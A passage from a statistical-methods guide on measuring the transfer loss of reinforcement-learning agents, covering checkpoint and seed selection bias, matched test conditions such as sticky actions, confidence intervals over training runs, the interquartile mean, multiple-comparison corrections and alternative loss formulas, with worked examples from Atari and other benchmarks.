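A run's best score can also exceed its final score because the policy got worse. *BiGym 2.0*, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot does household tasks, has examples of both causes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained each of the four methods in the table below three times on each of nine tasks, and tested about 20 checkpoints per run with 100 episodes per checkpoint. Their main result is the mean of the last five checkpoints, a rule they fixed in advance, but they also published the peaks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the nine tasks. The last column leaves out closing a dishwasher. ACT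 and DP learn by imitating human demonstrations, while CQN-AS and DEAS combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Last five | Gap | Gap without dishwasher closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 74.0 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| DP | 61.1 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0 | 50.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 6.6 |

Most of the difference between the methods' gaps comes from one task, dishwasher closing, where DEAS peaked at 97.0% on average and finished at 27.2%. An average over 100 independent episodes has a standard error of at most 5 points, so choosing the best of 20 checkpoints could add about 9 points through noise, far less than the observed gap of about 70. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a real decline late in training.

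However, the decline may be specific to one starting state. Dishwasher closing always starts from the same state, so its 100 episodes are nearly repeats of one another, and a slight change in the policy could turn nearly all of them from successes into failures. The drop shows that the later policies often fail from that state, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would do from others.

Moving a plate between two racks is a better example of noise. ACT's best checkpoints averaged 70.0% and its last five averaged 60.1%, a gap of 9.9 points. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error over 100 episodes is 4.9 points, and 1.87 times that is 9.1. Noise could therefore explain almost the whole gap, although we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

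The choice of rule also changes which method ranks first on this task. ACT scores 2.7 points higher than DP on peak scores but 1.6 points lower on the last five. DP's average has a standard error of about 4 points across its three runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

#### Re-testing the peak

An experimenter can separate the two causes by playing new episodes with both the best checkpoint and the last one. Let A and B be their first scores, and A′ and B′ their scores on the new episodes. The original gap then splits exactly into three parts:

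A − B = (A − A′) + (A′ − B′) + (B′ − B)

The first part, A − A′, is the luck that the best checkpoint loses on re-testing. A′ − B′ estimates how much the policy really declined. The last part averages zero, because nobody chose the last checkpoint for its score. Here are two invented runs with similar gaps:

| Run | First test, best and last | Re-test, best and last | Gap | Luck | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
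| Steady | 118 and 101 | 99 and 100 | 17 | 19 | −1 |
| Declining | 121 and 99 | 114 and 100 | 22 | 7 | 14 |

In the steady run, the peak disappears on re-testing, and the last checkpoint is as good as the earlier one. In the declining run, most of the peak remains, so a user would benefit from keeping the earlier checkpoint. The re-test needs enough episodes to distinguish these cases. With a standard deviation of 30 and 100 new episodes per checkpoint, the estimated decline has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 14 points but not one of 4.

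The new episodes also have to differ from the old ones. If the game always starts in the same state and neither the game nor the policy is random, a re-test repeats the first test exactly. Atari experimenters can avoid this by using new random seeds for the occasional random actions they add during testing.

Neighbouring checkpoints can hint at whether a decline is real, with less work. A real decline usually lowers the scores of several checkpoints in a row, while a single high score between two ordinary ones is more likely to be luck. DEAS's final score of 27.2% on the dishwasher averages 15 checkpoint tests, five from each of three runs, so one unlucky test cannot have produced it.

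When measuring a transfer loss, the experimenter should do this separately for each game, because further training can lower the target score while still raising the source score, as it did in Freeway.

### Margins that depend on the rule

Recomputing results under several selection rules shows which conclusions hold regardless of the rule. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) did this for language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The training method splits a partly written solution into several continuations and compares their outcomes. The paper tests four ways of choosing where to split, two of them new, on three models and two subjects, and scores each of the 24 combinations every 20 training steps.

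The main results use the checkpoint with the highest average across a subject's benchmarks. The paper also recomputed them using the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and using one fixed step for all the methods compared. Scores from a separate checkpoint for each benchmark were on average 0.52 points higher than the main results. They were higher than the fixed-step scores by 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. These figures imply that the main rule adds about 1.3 points over a fixed step, which is enough to change the order of methods with close scores.

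On mathematics with the model OLMo-3-7B, the new method Probe-JS leads the other new method, Lens-Shift, by 23.3 to 22.2 under the main rule, but both score 21.2 at the fixed step. On programming with Qwen3-4B, Probe-JS leads under the main rule, but an existing method leads at the fixed step, and all four scores are within 0.8 points of each other. Still, one of the new methods has the highest mathematics average on all three models under every rule. Selection did not create that lead, because it raised the existing methods' scores slightly more.

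The recomputation does not remove all of the bias from the main results, because the published scores come from the same benchmarks used to choose the checkpoint. The number of scores to choose from also differed between methods. In the OLMo mathematics runs, Probe-JS trained for 340 steps, which allows 17 scores, and one existing method trained for 460, which allows 23. This difference favours the existing method, but only slightly, because e_N is 1.79 for 17 scores and 1.93 for 23.

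A transfer study can run the same check with the checkpoint scores it already has. If one agent's loss is 3 points smaller than another's, but changing the selection rule shifts the losses by 5 points, the study has not established which agent transfers better. The check cannot use the rule that picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, because both scores in a loss must come from the same checkpoint.

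### The best of several training seeds

Reporting the best of several training runs introduces the same error as reporting the best checkpoint. On average, the best of five runs scores about 1.16 between-run standard deviations above the mean. If source scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs, the best of five averages 111.6. If target scores vary independently around 60, the loss for the run with the best source score is 46% instead of 40%. Choosing the run with the best target score would make the loss too small.

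Re-testing the best run on fresh episodes does not correct this bias. That run may really have produced a better policy, in which case the re-test will confirm its score. But the score still overstates how well the algorithm does in a typical run, which only new training runs can measure.

In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network on small planning problems and tested it without further training on much larger ones. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the training problems have up to 29 blocks and the test problems up to 488. For each type of problem, they trained with five seeds and reported the run with the best validation score. They also reported averages over five seeds. The table shows the percentage of 90 test problems solved, with the standard deviation between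 runs after the average.

| Type of problem | Selected run | Average of five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 83 ± 24 |
| Satellite | 61 | 44 ± 10 |
| Miconic | 100 | 96 ± 9 |
| Ferry | 87 | 92 ± 9 |
| Transport | 73 | 85 ± 15 |

The selected run did worse than average on Ferry and Transport because Aichmüller and colleagues selected runs by their scores on validation problems, and luck in those scores does not carry over to the test. Across all ten types of problem, the selected runs solved 62% and the average runs 59%, so the overall effect is modest, but it matters more for individual claims. Aichmüller and colleagues describe their 100% on Blocksworld as better than every competing method, two of which solved 98%. An average run, at 83%, would come behind both, although the comparison would be fair only if the 98% figures were averages too.

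In a separate comparison on other problems, the checkpoints selected on the validation set were often poor, so Aichmüller and colleagues also used test problems from the benchmark to select them. They never trained on those problems, but the results are still target-selected.

Agarwal and colleagues say that best-of-seeds reporting evaluates a different algorithm, even if, as its supporters can argue, a user would also train several agents and keep the best. If A is the original algorithm, training it N times and keeping the best run is an algorithm A^N, so one best-of-five result is a single run of A⁵. Measuring A⁵ five times takes 25 training runs, and its competitors should get the same number of attempts.

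*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) shows how misleading the best seed can be. The agent solves equations one algebraic step at a time. For the main result, O'Keeffe chose checkpoints on 30% of the held-out equations, scored them on the other 70%, and averaged the scores of all five seeds. When the agent always took its most probable step, it solved 67% of the equations on average, with individual seeds ranging from 40% to 80%.

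On a benchmark ten times as large, runs with the same code, data and hyperparameters split into two groups. Some solved between 27% and 91% of the equations, and the rest solved 10% or less. Reporting only the best seed would give 91% for a method that sometimes hardly works. An average would also hide the split, so this kind of result requires reporting the score of every run.

Leaving out failed runs is a milder form of the same selection. In another experiment, O'Keeffe trained eight seeds, three of which stalled and solved almost nothing. The reported 73% success rate is the average of the other five. O'Keeffe discloses this and reports the stalled seeds separately. The average over all eight would be about 46%.

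## Running the test: episodes, training seeds and uncertainty

After choosing a checkpoint, the experimenter has the frozen policy play new episodes of both the source and the target game. Scores from the training log should not replace the source test, because they can be too low or, as in earlier work that Echevarrieta and colleagues cite, too high. Both tests should run under the same conditions. Otherwise, the experimenter may mistake a difference between the two test programs for a transfer loss.

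### The same conditions in both games

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so in an emulator the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for the best sequence of actions and replays it. After 50 million frames of Space Invaders, the Brute scored 1,432 points and DQN scored 673.

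To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. In every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions during training, the Brute scored 148, while DQN scored 687. If an experimenter tested a memorised sequence on the source game without sticky actions and on the target game with them, the score would fall sharply even if the two games were identical.

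D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found the same weakness in tests of agents that operate computers and phones. On a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, a script that replayed recorded clicks without reading the screen succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, and the model that had produced the recordings on 70.6%. On a benchmark with varying data and starting screens, the script succeeded on 6.9% and the model on 45.7%.

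Sticky actions also make a few games harder for ordinary agents. Machado and colleagues got lower DQN scores in Breakout, Gopher and Pong than earlier publications had reported. Anyone who took a source score from an older paper and measured the target score with sticky actions would count this difference as transfer loss. The table lists other settings that can cause the same problem.

| Setting | Common choice | How a mismatch could look like a transfer loss |
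|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Up to 30 idle actions | A policy that enters Pong in mid-game can no longer win all 21 points |
| Frame skip | One decision every 4 frames | With 5 frames, the policy reacts later and the ball moves further between inputs |
| Action set | Only the actions the game uses | If the target adds an action, the output that meant "up" may now mean "fire" |
| Random actions | 0.1% | Some published code uses 5%, which can ruin a precise policy |
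| Time limit | 30 minutes of play | A shorter limit on the target cuts off points |
| End of episode | Game over | Stopping at the first lost life on the target counts only part of a game |
| Reward | The game's own score | Training code often reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1, which shrinks the score |

Any of these mismatches can also hide a loss if it lowers the source score instead. Idle actions at the start of an episode do not randomise every game. Machado and colleagues point out that idle actions have no effect in Freeway, so a Freeway test needs another source of randomness, such as sticky actions.

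Some agents also rescale their input using a running mean and standard deviation updated during training. The experimenter has to save these statistics with the weights and freeze both during testing. If the test program starts with new statistics, the policy receives inputs on a scale it wasn't trained on. If the program keeps updating the saved ones, the agent is adapting to the target game, and the test is no longer strictly zero-shot. This matters little for pixels, which most programs divide by 255, but it can matter a lot for object positions or memory values.

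A simple check is to run the source game through the program written for the target, with the modification switched off. The loss should be zero apart from noise. Blüml and colleagues tested IMPALA on a different computer and with different software from the other agents, because the pretrained IMPALA models required it. If both of IMPALA's scores came from that set-up, its own loss is unaffected, but this check would make comparisons with the other agents safer.

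### Why training runs are the unit

Running thousands of episodes with one trained policy measures that policy precisely, but it can't show how PPO usually transfers, because another training run may produce a policy that behaves differently. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares a trained agent to one rat in a maze and an algorithm with fixed hyperparameters to a subspecies of rat. Watching one rat run the maze 1,000 times reveals little about how other rats would do.

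Suppose the experimenter trains S policies and tests each for E episodes. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of true mean scores between training runs, and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. The variance of the overall average is then

Var = σ_b²/S + σ_e²/(S × E)

Playing more episodes shrinks only the second term. The table uses σ_b = 15 and σ_e = 30. Its last column gives the approximate standard error that results from wrongly treating all episodes as independent.

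| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error | If all episodes counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10.2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

With three training runs, increasing the test episodes per run from 10 to 100 reduces the standard error only from 10.2 to 8.8, and no number of episodes can bring it below 8.7. Ten runs of 10 episodes each reduce it to 5.6. They require more training than three runs of 100 episodes, but only a third as many test episodes. Treating episodes as independent is most misleading when the experimenter has played the most episodes. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, explains that outcomes within a seed are not independent evidence about the training method because they come from the same checkpoint.

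### What "seeds" means in the HackAtari study

Blüml and colleagues report 30 episodes for each agent and game version, but they describe the seeds inconsistently. The main text mentions "at least 3 different evaluation seeds per agent", which suggests that the seeds were used in testing. A figure caption refers to "3 seeded trained agents (30 evaluations each)", which suggests three training runs and 90 episodes. The appendix describes three seeds with ten episodes each. It also gives a total of about 1,500 episodes per agent over 50 game versions, which is again 30 per version.

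For PPO, "three seeds" fairly clearly means three training runs, because Blüml and colleagues trained it themselves. They downloaded most of the other agents, and for some of these "three seeds" could mean three training runs or three test runs of a single policy. The table shows how much this difference matters, using the same standard deviations as before.

| Reading | Standard error for the tested policies | Standard error for the method |
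|---|---|---|
| Three training runs, ten episodes each | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Three training runs, 30 episodes each | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| One training run, 30 episodes | 5.5 | 16.0 |

With only one training run, the experimenter could not estimate the 16.0, because a single run gives no information about differences between runs. A confidence interval computed from its 30 episodes would describe only that run's policy.

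What IMPALA's win against the still opponent in Pong shows depends on whether the result comes from three training runs or one. Three runs would be modest evidence that IMPALA tends not to rely on the opponent's paddle, while one run would show only that a single policy did not. Conclusions about all 17 games are firmer in either case, because agents are trained separately on each game, which gives at least 17 runs for every algorithm tested on all of them. A published table with one row per episode, listing the training run, checkpoint, game version, test seed and score, would settle how many runs there were.

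### Calculating the loss within each training run

The same frozen policy plays both games, so the experimenter can calculate a loss for each training run before averaging. Here are five invented runs:

| Training run | Source | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| 2 | 95 | 79 | 16 |
| 3 | 100 | 86 | 14 |
| 4 | 110 | 93 | 17 |
| 5 | 115 | 101 | 14 |
| Mean | 100 | 85 | 15 |

A simple 95% interval for a mean is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs, and t is 2.78 for five runs. It gives 83 to 117 for the source score and 68 to 102 for the target score. The loss is clear even though these intervals overlap widely, because every run lost between 14 and 17 points and the interval for the mean loss is 13.2 to 16.8.

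The two approaches differ because runs that do well on the source game here also do well on the target:

Var(loss) = Var(source) + Var(target) − 2 × Cov(source, target)

Comparing separate intervals for the source and target scores ignores the covariance between them. If policies that score well on the source game tend to score badly on the target game, as can happen when they learn a shortcut during longer training, the covariance is negative and the interval for the loss is wider.

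Reinforcement-learning scores are often skewed, so many researchers use a bootstrap instead of the t formula. For the five runs above, this means drawing five losses at random, allowing repeats, averaging them, and repeating the process thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of those averages, here 14.0 to 16.2. The episodes don't need to be resampled as well, because each run's loss already includes the noise from its episodes. If one policy plays several targets, the experimenter should average its losses across them before resampling runs, as *When Do Options Help?* (2026) does when it pools several test conditions.

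*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs runs of different methods in the same way, by giving run i of each method the same random seed. Pairing by seed is less reliable for neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER, one of the Atari 100k algorithms, 100 times and then again with the same seeds. They found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because computations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Source and target scores from one saved policy do not have this problem.

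### How many training runs

A standard formula gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference Δ between two methods, when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16 × σ²/Δ²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to applying reinforcement learning to already-trained models, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points and calculates from this that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes about 99.

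Detecting a loss in one method takes half as many runs per method as comparing the losses of two. If losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 18 runs to detect a loss of 10 points, and 36 per method to detect a 10-point difference between two methods' losses. A handful of runs would be enough to detect a fall as large as PPO's 33 points in Pong. A study with three runs can therefore show that a method fails badly on a target, but can rarely rank two methods that both lose points.

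*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how uncertainty shrinks with more seeds. Averaged over tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. The main results use ten seeds, which gave about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

Bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. The chance that all three draws in a bootstrap resample pick the run with the smallest loss is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This exceeds the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval extends from the smallest loss to the largest. Three runs all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the median only 75% of the time. For the mean score in a single game, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals need at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and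 that in many games even 30 are not enough.

The bootstrap also fails when all results are the same. If a policy scores zero in all 30 episodes, every resample averages zero and the interval has no width. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for success rates, which avoids this problem. After no successes in n attempts, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). After 30 scoreless episodes, the policy's chance of scoring in any one episode could still be as high as 11%. If all three training runs fail, the share of runs that would succeed could still be as high as 56%.

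### Summarising many games

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) for combining results from many games. The experimenter puts the scores on a common scale, pools them across all runs and games, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. A few very high scores affect the IQM less than they affect the mean, and the IQM varies less than the median when the experiment is repeated.

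A stratified bootstrap gives the confidence interval for the IQM. The program resamples each game's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs per game the same, then calculates the IQM across all the resampled runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) did this 50,000 times with three runs on each of 56 games. Pooling the games reduces the number of runs needed per game. Agarwal and colleagues found that about ten runs per game gave good intervals for the IQM, but three were too few. In a transfer study, the program should resample each run's source score and all its target scores together to preserve their pairing.

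The interval describes what would happen with new training runs on the same games. Estimating how a method would do on other games requires resampling the games too, which Agarwal and colleagues found makes intervals much wider.

#### What the IQM hides

Suppose two methods each play 20 target games, with the same number of runs per game. Method A keeps 80% of its source score in every game. Method B keeps 80% in 15 games and nothing in the other five. The interquartile mean is 80% for both, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which for B are exactly the scores from the five failed games. The ordinary mean is 80% for A and 60% for B.

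In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), almost all five runs of some Atari games were in the top quarter, so the IQM removed whole games instead of occasional lucky or unlucky runs. Blüml and colleagues report that IMPALA's IQM over 17 changed games remained above human level, yet the agent scored zero in the changed versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. With three results per game, the IQM discards the lowest 12 of 51 results, which is exactly the number from those four games. The average may be correct, but it leaves out the worst failures of transfer in the study.

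Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. In *SUN* (2026), one version of a method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, because it collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. *SUN* treats the IQM as the better measure of typical performance. *R2R2* (2026) also emphasises the mean, because its method mainly prevents failed runs, which the IQM largely ignores. The *R2R2* view is more convincing for a transfer test, since complete failure on a changed game is one of the main things the test is meant to find. The IQM is still useful, but a report should put the mean of the lowest quarter of scores beside it, as Agarwal and colleagues also suggest.

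A performance profile avoids choosing a single summary. For M games with N runs each, it plots the share of runs whose score x exceeds a threshold τ:

F(τ) = (1/MN) × number of runs with x > τ

This curve covers every τ from the lowest score to the highest. At a threshold of 50% of the source score, method A's curve is at 100% and method B's is at 75%, so method B's failures are visible. Plotting source and target scores as two curves shows whether a loss comes from a small fall in most games or a large fall in a few. But the curves don't show which game each run belongs to, so readers also need the table of individual games.

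### Correcting for many target games

A study with many targets is likely to find at least one apparent loss by chance. Blüml and colleagues, for example, tested 32 game variations. In 32 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A study needs to correct for this if it lists the games in which an agent's score fell, but not if it reports a single average loss that was planned in advance.

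The usual corrections adjust p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by that number, the next by one less, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Both limit the chance of any false alarm at all. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Here are four invented targets:

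| Target | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the loss is significant on one target with Bonferroni, two with Holm and three with Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same protection, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) used Holm's method to compare a new method with its competitors in ten environments, with ten runs per method. It corrected separately for each type of competitor, and 28 of 30 comparisons remained significant.

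Experimenters have to fix the group of comparisons they will correct for before anyone sees the results, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does for language models. Otherwise, they could weaken the correction by dropping targets that showed no loss. That paper also calculates that, with 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires 2.11 times as much data to detect the same difference.

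Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and prefer confidence intervals, which the experimenter can also correct for multiple comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods and recommends Šidák's for samples below 100. To be 95% confident in all m intervals at once, the experimenter calculates each at a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m), which is 99.84% for 32 targets.

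Three training runs are too few for this correction. Their 95% bootstrap interval already extends from the smallest loss to the largest, so raising the level to 99.84% does not widen it. An interval from the t formula becomes almost six times as wide. With so few runs, the experimenter can test one planned average over all targets and report the losses for individual games as descriptions, without claiming that each one is established.

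## Calculating the performance loss

The test produces two scores for each frozen policy, S on the source game and T on the target. To calculate a loss from them, the experimenter has to choose a zero point and a divisor, and the same two scores can give a loss of 50% or 1% depending on those choices. The formula should therefore be in the written plan before anyone has seen a target score.

### The formulas

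The absolute loss is S − T, in points. In Pong it can range from −42 to 42. Calculating it requires no other scores and never involves dividing by zero, but it is unsuitable for comparing games, because 33 points is most of the scale in Pong and negligible in Star Gunner, where scores exceed 100,000. It can also mislead within one game if the target awards points differently. Kirk and colleagues note that the size of the gap may then mean little, and that it is useful only for comparing algorithms.

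The relative loss divides by the source score:

relative loss = (S − T) / S

A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means that the policy lost all its points. Gains appear as negative values with no lower limit. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formula, with the sign reversed, for agents that play Breakout after a change of colours. The formula works for Breakout because scores cannot fall below zero, but it fails in games with negative scores and becomes unstable when S is close to zero.

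Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of a random policy, R, measured separately in each version of the game:

performance change = [(T − R_target) − (S − R_source)] / |S − R_source|

A negative change is a loss. At −100% the policy scores the same as random play, below −100% it does worse, and at +100% its advantage over random play has doubled. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 against either opponent, so PPO's advantage falls from 38.6 points to 5.6 against the still opponent, a change of −85%.

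The calculation is unreliable when the source score is close to that of random play, because the divisor is then small. In one version of Bowling, only the top two pins are in the game. PPO scored 67 in normal Bowling and 80 in this version, but random play scored 90 there, so the performance change is far below zero even though PPO's score rose. The change is −369% using the study's own random score for normal Bowling, 63, and −124% using the older score it also lists, 23.1. The 63 may be a copying error, because it matches PPO's score on another Bowling version, including the confidence interval.

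The human-normalised score puts each score A on a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference H is 1:

human-normalised score = (A − R) / |H − R|

The loss is the source value minus the target value. If both values use the same H and R, the random score cancels and leaves (S − T) / |H − R|, which is the absolute loss in units of |H − R|. That unit varies a lot between games. The expert human reference is only 12 points above random play in Boxing, but about 6,600 points above it in Ms. Pac-Man. When PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 in Boxing with a red player, it lost 833 percentage points on this scale. When its score fell from 7,225 to 357 in a different Ms. Pac-Man maze, it lost 103 percentage points. PPO lost nearly all of its score in both games, yet Boxing would count eight times as much in an average.

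The last measure compares the transferred policy with a target-trained reference, E:

share of reference = T / E

Rusu and colleagues present all their transfer results this way because their game versions differ in difficulty and scoring. On the source game, the agent is its own reference, so its share is 100% and the loss is 100% minus its share on the target. One can also subtract F, the score of a simple policy on the target, from both terms, which gives (T − F) / (E − F). Both forms fail when the reference agent has learned little or nothing.

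### One result, four percentages

These measures differ widely for the Freeway version with varying speeds, which the table compares with Space Invaders with moving shields. The scores come from Farebrother and colleagues. The simple policy repeats the best single action throughout the game.

| | Freeway, varying speeds | Space Invaders, moving shields |
|---|---|---|
| Default-trained agent, default game | 31.4 | 698.8 |
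| Default-trained agent, target | 15.8 | 258.9 |
| Target-trained agent, target | 29.9 | 753.6 |
| Best single action, default game | 23.0 | 243.6 |
| Best single action, target | 7.5 | 192.6 |
| **Relative loss** | 50% | 63% |
| **Relative loss, single-action scores subtracted** | 1% | 85% |
| **Share of target-trained score** | 53% | 34% |
| **Share, single-action score subtracted** | 37% | 12% |

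The 50% loss in Freeway means that the agent gets half as many chickens across the road in the target game as in the default game. This figure is enough for readers who only want to compare the number of crossings.

The 1% loss is measured relative to a chicken that always walks up. The agent beats that constant policy by 8.4 points in the default game and by 8.3 in the target. Its own score falls by 15.6 points between the two games, while the constant policy's falls by 15.5. However, DQN reaches 29.9 in the target when it trains there, almost as high as its score in the default game, so these drops don't show that the target is simply harder. The varying speeds hurt a chicken that ignores the traffic but have little effect on an agent that has practised with them.

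For this reason, the agent looks much worse when compared with one trained on the target. It scores 53% of the points that DQN can get after 50 million frames of training on the target. Training on the target adds 22.4 points to the score of a constant policy of always walking up, and the transferred agent achieves 8.3 points of that gain, or 37%. In the default game, a trained agent beats the constant policy by only 8.4 points, so the transferred agent has kept about the same advantage even though a much larger one is possible in the target game.

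All four percentages are correct because each has a different numerator and denominator. A paper could correctly report the 1% to support a claim of robust transfer, or report the 37% as a loss of 63% to support a claim of brittleness.

The 1% loss is also the least certain of the four. If the published standard deviations for the single action describe five runs, as those for the agents do, the standard error of this loss is about 17 percentage points. Subtraction makes the numbers smaller without reducing their errors, so a corrected loss needs more data than a raw loss for the same precision.

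In Space Invaders the subtraction has the opposite effect and raises the loss from 63% to 85%. Write F_S and F_T for the simple policy's scores on source and target. As long as the agent beats the simple policy on the source, subtraction increases the relative loss whenever

F_T / F_S > T / S

The loss grows if the simple policy keeps a larger share of its score than the agent does. This happens in Space Invaders, where the single action keeps 79% and the agent 37%, but not in Freeway, where the single action keeps 33% and the agent 50%. In Space Invaders with moving shields, any ship could get much of the agent's remaining score by repeating one action, so the larger loss better describes the agent's remaining skill.

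The choice of simple policy matters as much as the decision to subtract its score. Blüml and colleagues found that random play scores exactly zero in default Freeway, since a chicken that moves at random rarely gets across. If random play also scores about zero with varying speeds, subtracting it would leave their performance change for this agent at −50%, the same as without correction. Random play is a weak standard in a game where holding the joystick up earns 23 points. An experimenter can report the scores of both policies and subtract the higher one.

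Subtracting the simple policy's score doesn't help when that policy beats the trained agents. In Freeway with dense traffic and the higher difficulty, the transferred agent scored 0.1, the target-trained agent scored 0.0, and repeating a single action scored 4.2. The corrected share is (0.1 − 4.2) / (0.0 − 4.2), or 98%, even though the transferred agent hardly ever crossed the road. With dense traffic and the normal difficulty, the same formula gives 2,400%. When either difference is negative, the report should give the raw scores and leave the share blank.

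### Negative scores and changed scoring

In Fishing Derby, the score is the agent's catch minus the opponent's, so it can be negative. One HackAtari version swaps the fish between the two sides of the pond. The table shows the scores that Blüml and colleagues measured for four agents that did badly on this version. The last column recalculates the relative loss after adding 99 to each score, since the lowest possible score is −99.

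| Agent | Source | Target | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Relative loss, measured from −99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 5 | −84 | 89 | 1,780% | 86% |
| DQN | 32 | −90 | 122 | 381% | 93% |
| MDQN | 42 | −94 | 136 | 324% | 96% |
| PPO | 41 | −98 | 139 | 339% | 99% |

C51 lost the fewest points and had the best target score of the four, but its relative loss is by far the largest because its source score was close to zero. An agent with a source score of −5 would have a negative divisor, so its loss would appear as a gain. Subtracting the lowest possible score from every score solves both problems. Subtracting the random scores would also work if they are well below the agents' source scores, but the study's table of random scores covers only the 15 games of the human study, which don't include Fishing Derby.

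In Asterix, the percentage change is misleading even after subtracting the score of random play. With Obelix as the player's character, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, a gain of 6,680%, or 7,064% after the subtraction. The description of this version mentions only the change of character, not scoring. But the score of random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063 points, most likely because the objects that Obelix collects are worth more, though longer survival could also contribute.

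Suppose every point in the target is worth k times as much and the agent plays exactly as before. Its score is then kS and the random score kR, so the performance change is

[k(S − R) − (S − R)] / (S − R) = k − 1

If a change in scoring caused the whole rise in the random score, k would be 9.4, and an agent whose play had not changed would show a gain of about 840%. The score of i-DQN, another descendant of DQN, rose from 4,017 to 6,269, a performance change of +11%. Unchanged play at 9.4 times the points would have earned about 38,000, so this apparent gain may really be a loss of more than 80%. IMPALA scored about seven times what unchanged play would explain.

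The Bank Heist version in the human study also changes the scoring. It fixes the reward for robbing a bank at 50 points, which Blüml and colleagues describe as an increase. Before calculating the loss, an experimenter should run a random policy and a simple fixed policy on both versions. If both scores rise by a similar factor, the scoring has probably changed, and the raw loss means little.

#### Human references from the original game

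A human reference measured on the target would correct for a change in scoring. The expert scores that Blüml and colleagues use do not, because they exist only for the original games. Professional testers set these scores, which were taken from a 2020 paper by Badia and colleagues. The human-normalised scores on changed games therefore compare an agent playing the new version with an expert playing the old one. An agent that is "superhuman" on this measure may be worse than a person who plays the same version.

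The 128 people in the human study give a better comparison for Asterix, because they played both versions. Their average score rose from 1,358 to 20,384. IMPALA's score rose 68-fold in points, but only by a factor of 4.5 relative to these players, from 292% of human performance to 1,300%. The players were not experts, however, and had practised first.

The expert references also need checking. The study's table gives 7,127.7 for Amidar and 1,719.5 for Asterix. Other Atari papers give those numbers for Alien and Amidar, the games one place earlier in the alphabetical list, and 8,503.3 for Asterix. The entries are probably shifted by one row. IMPALA plays normal Asterix at 221% of expert level if the reference is 1,719.5, but at 40% if it is 8,503.3. It is unclear whether the shift also affected the published averages.

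### Why a target-trained reference is not a ceiling

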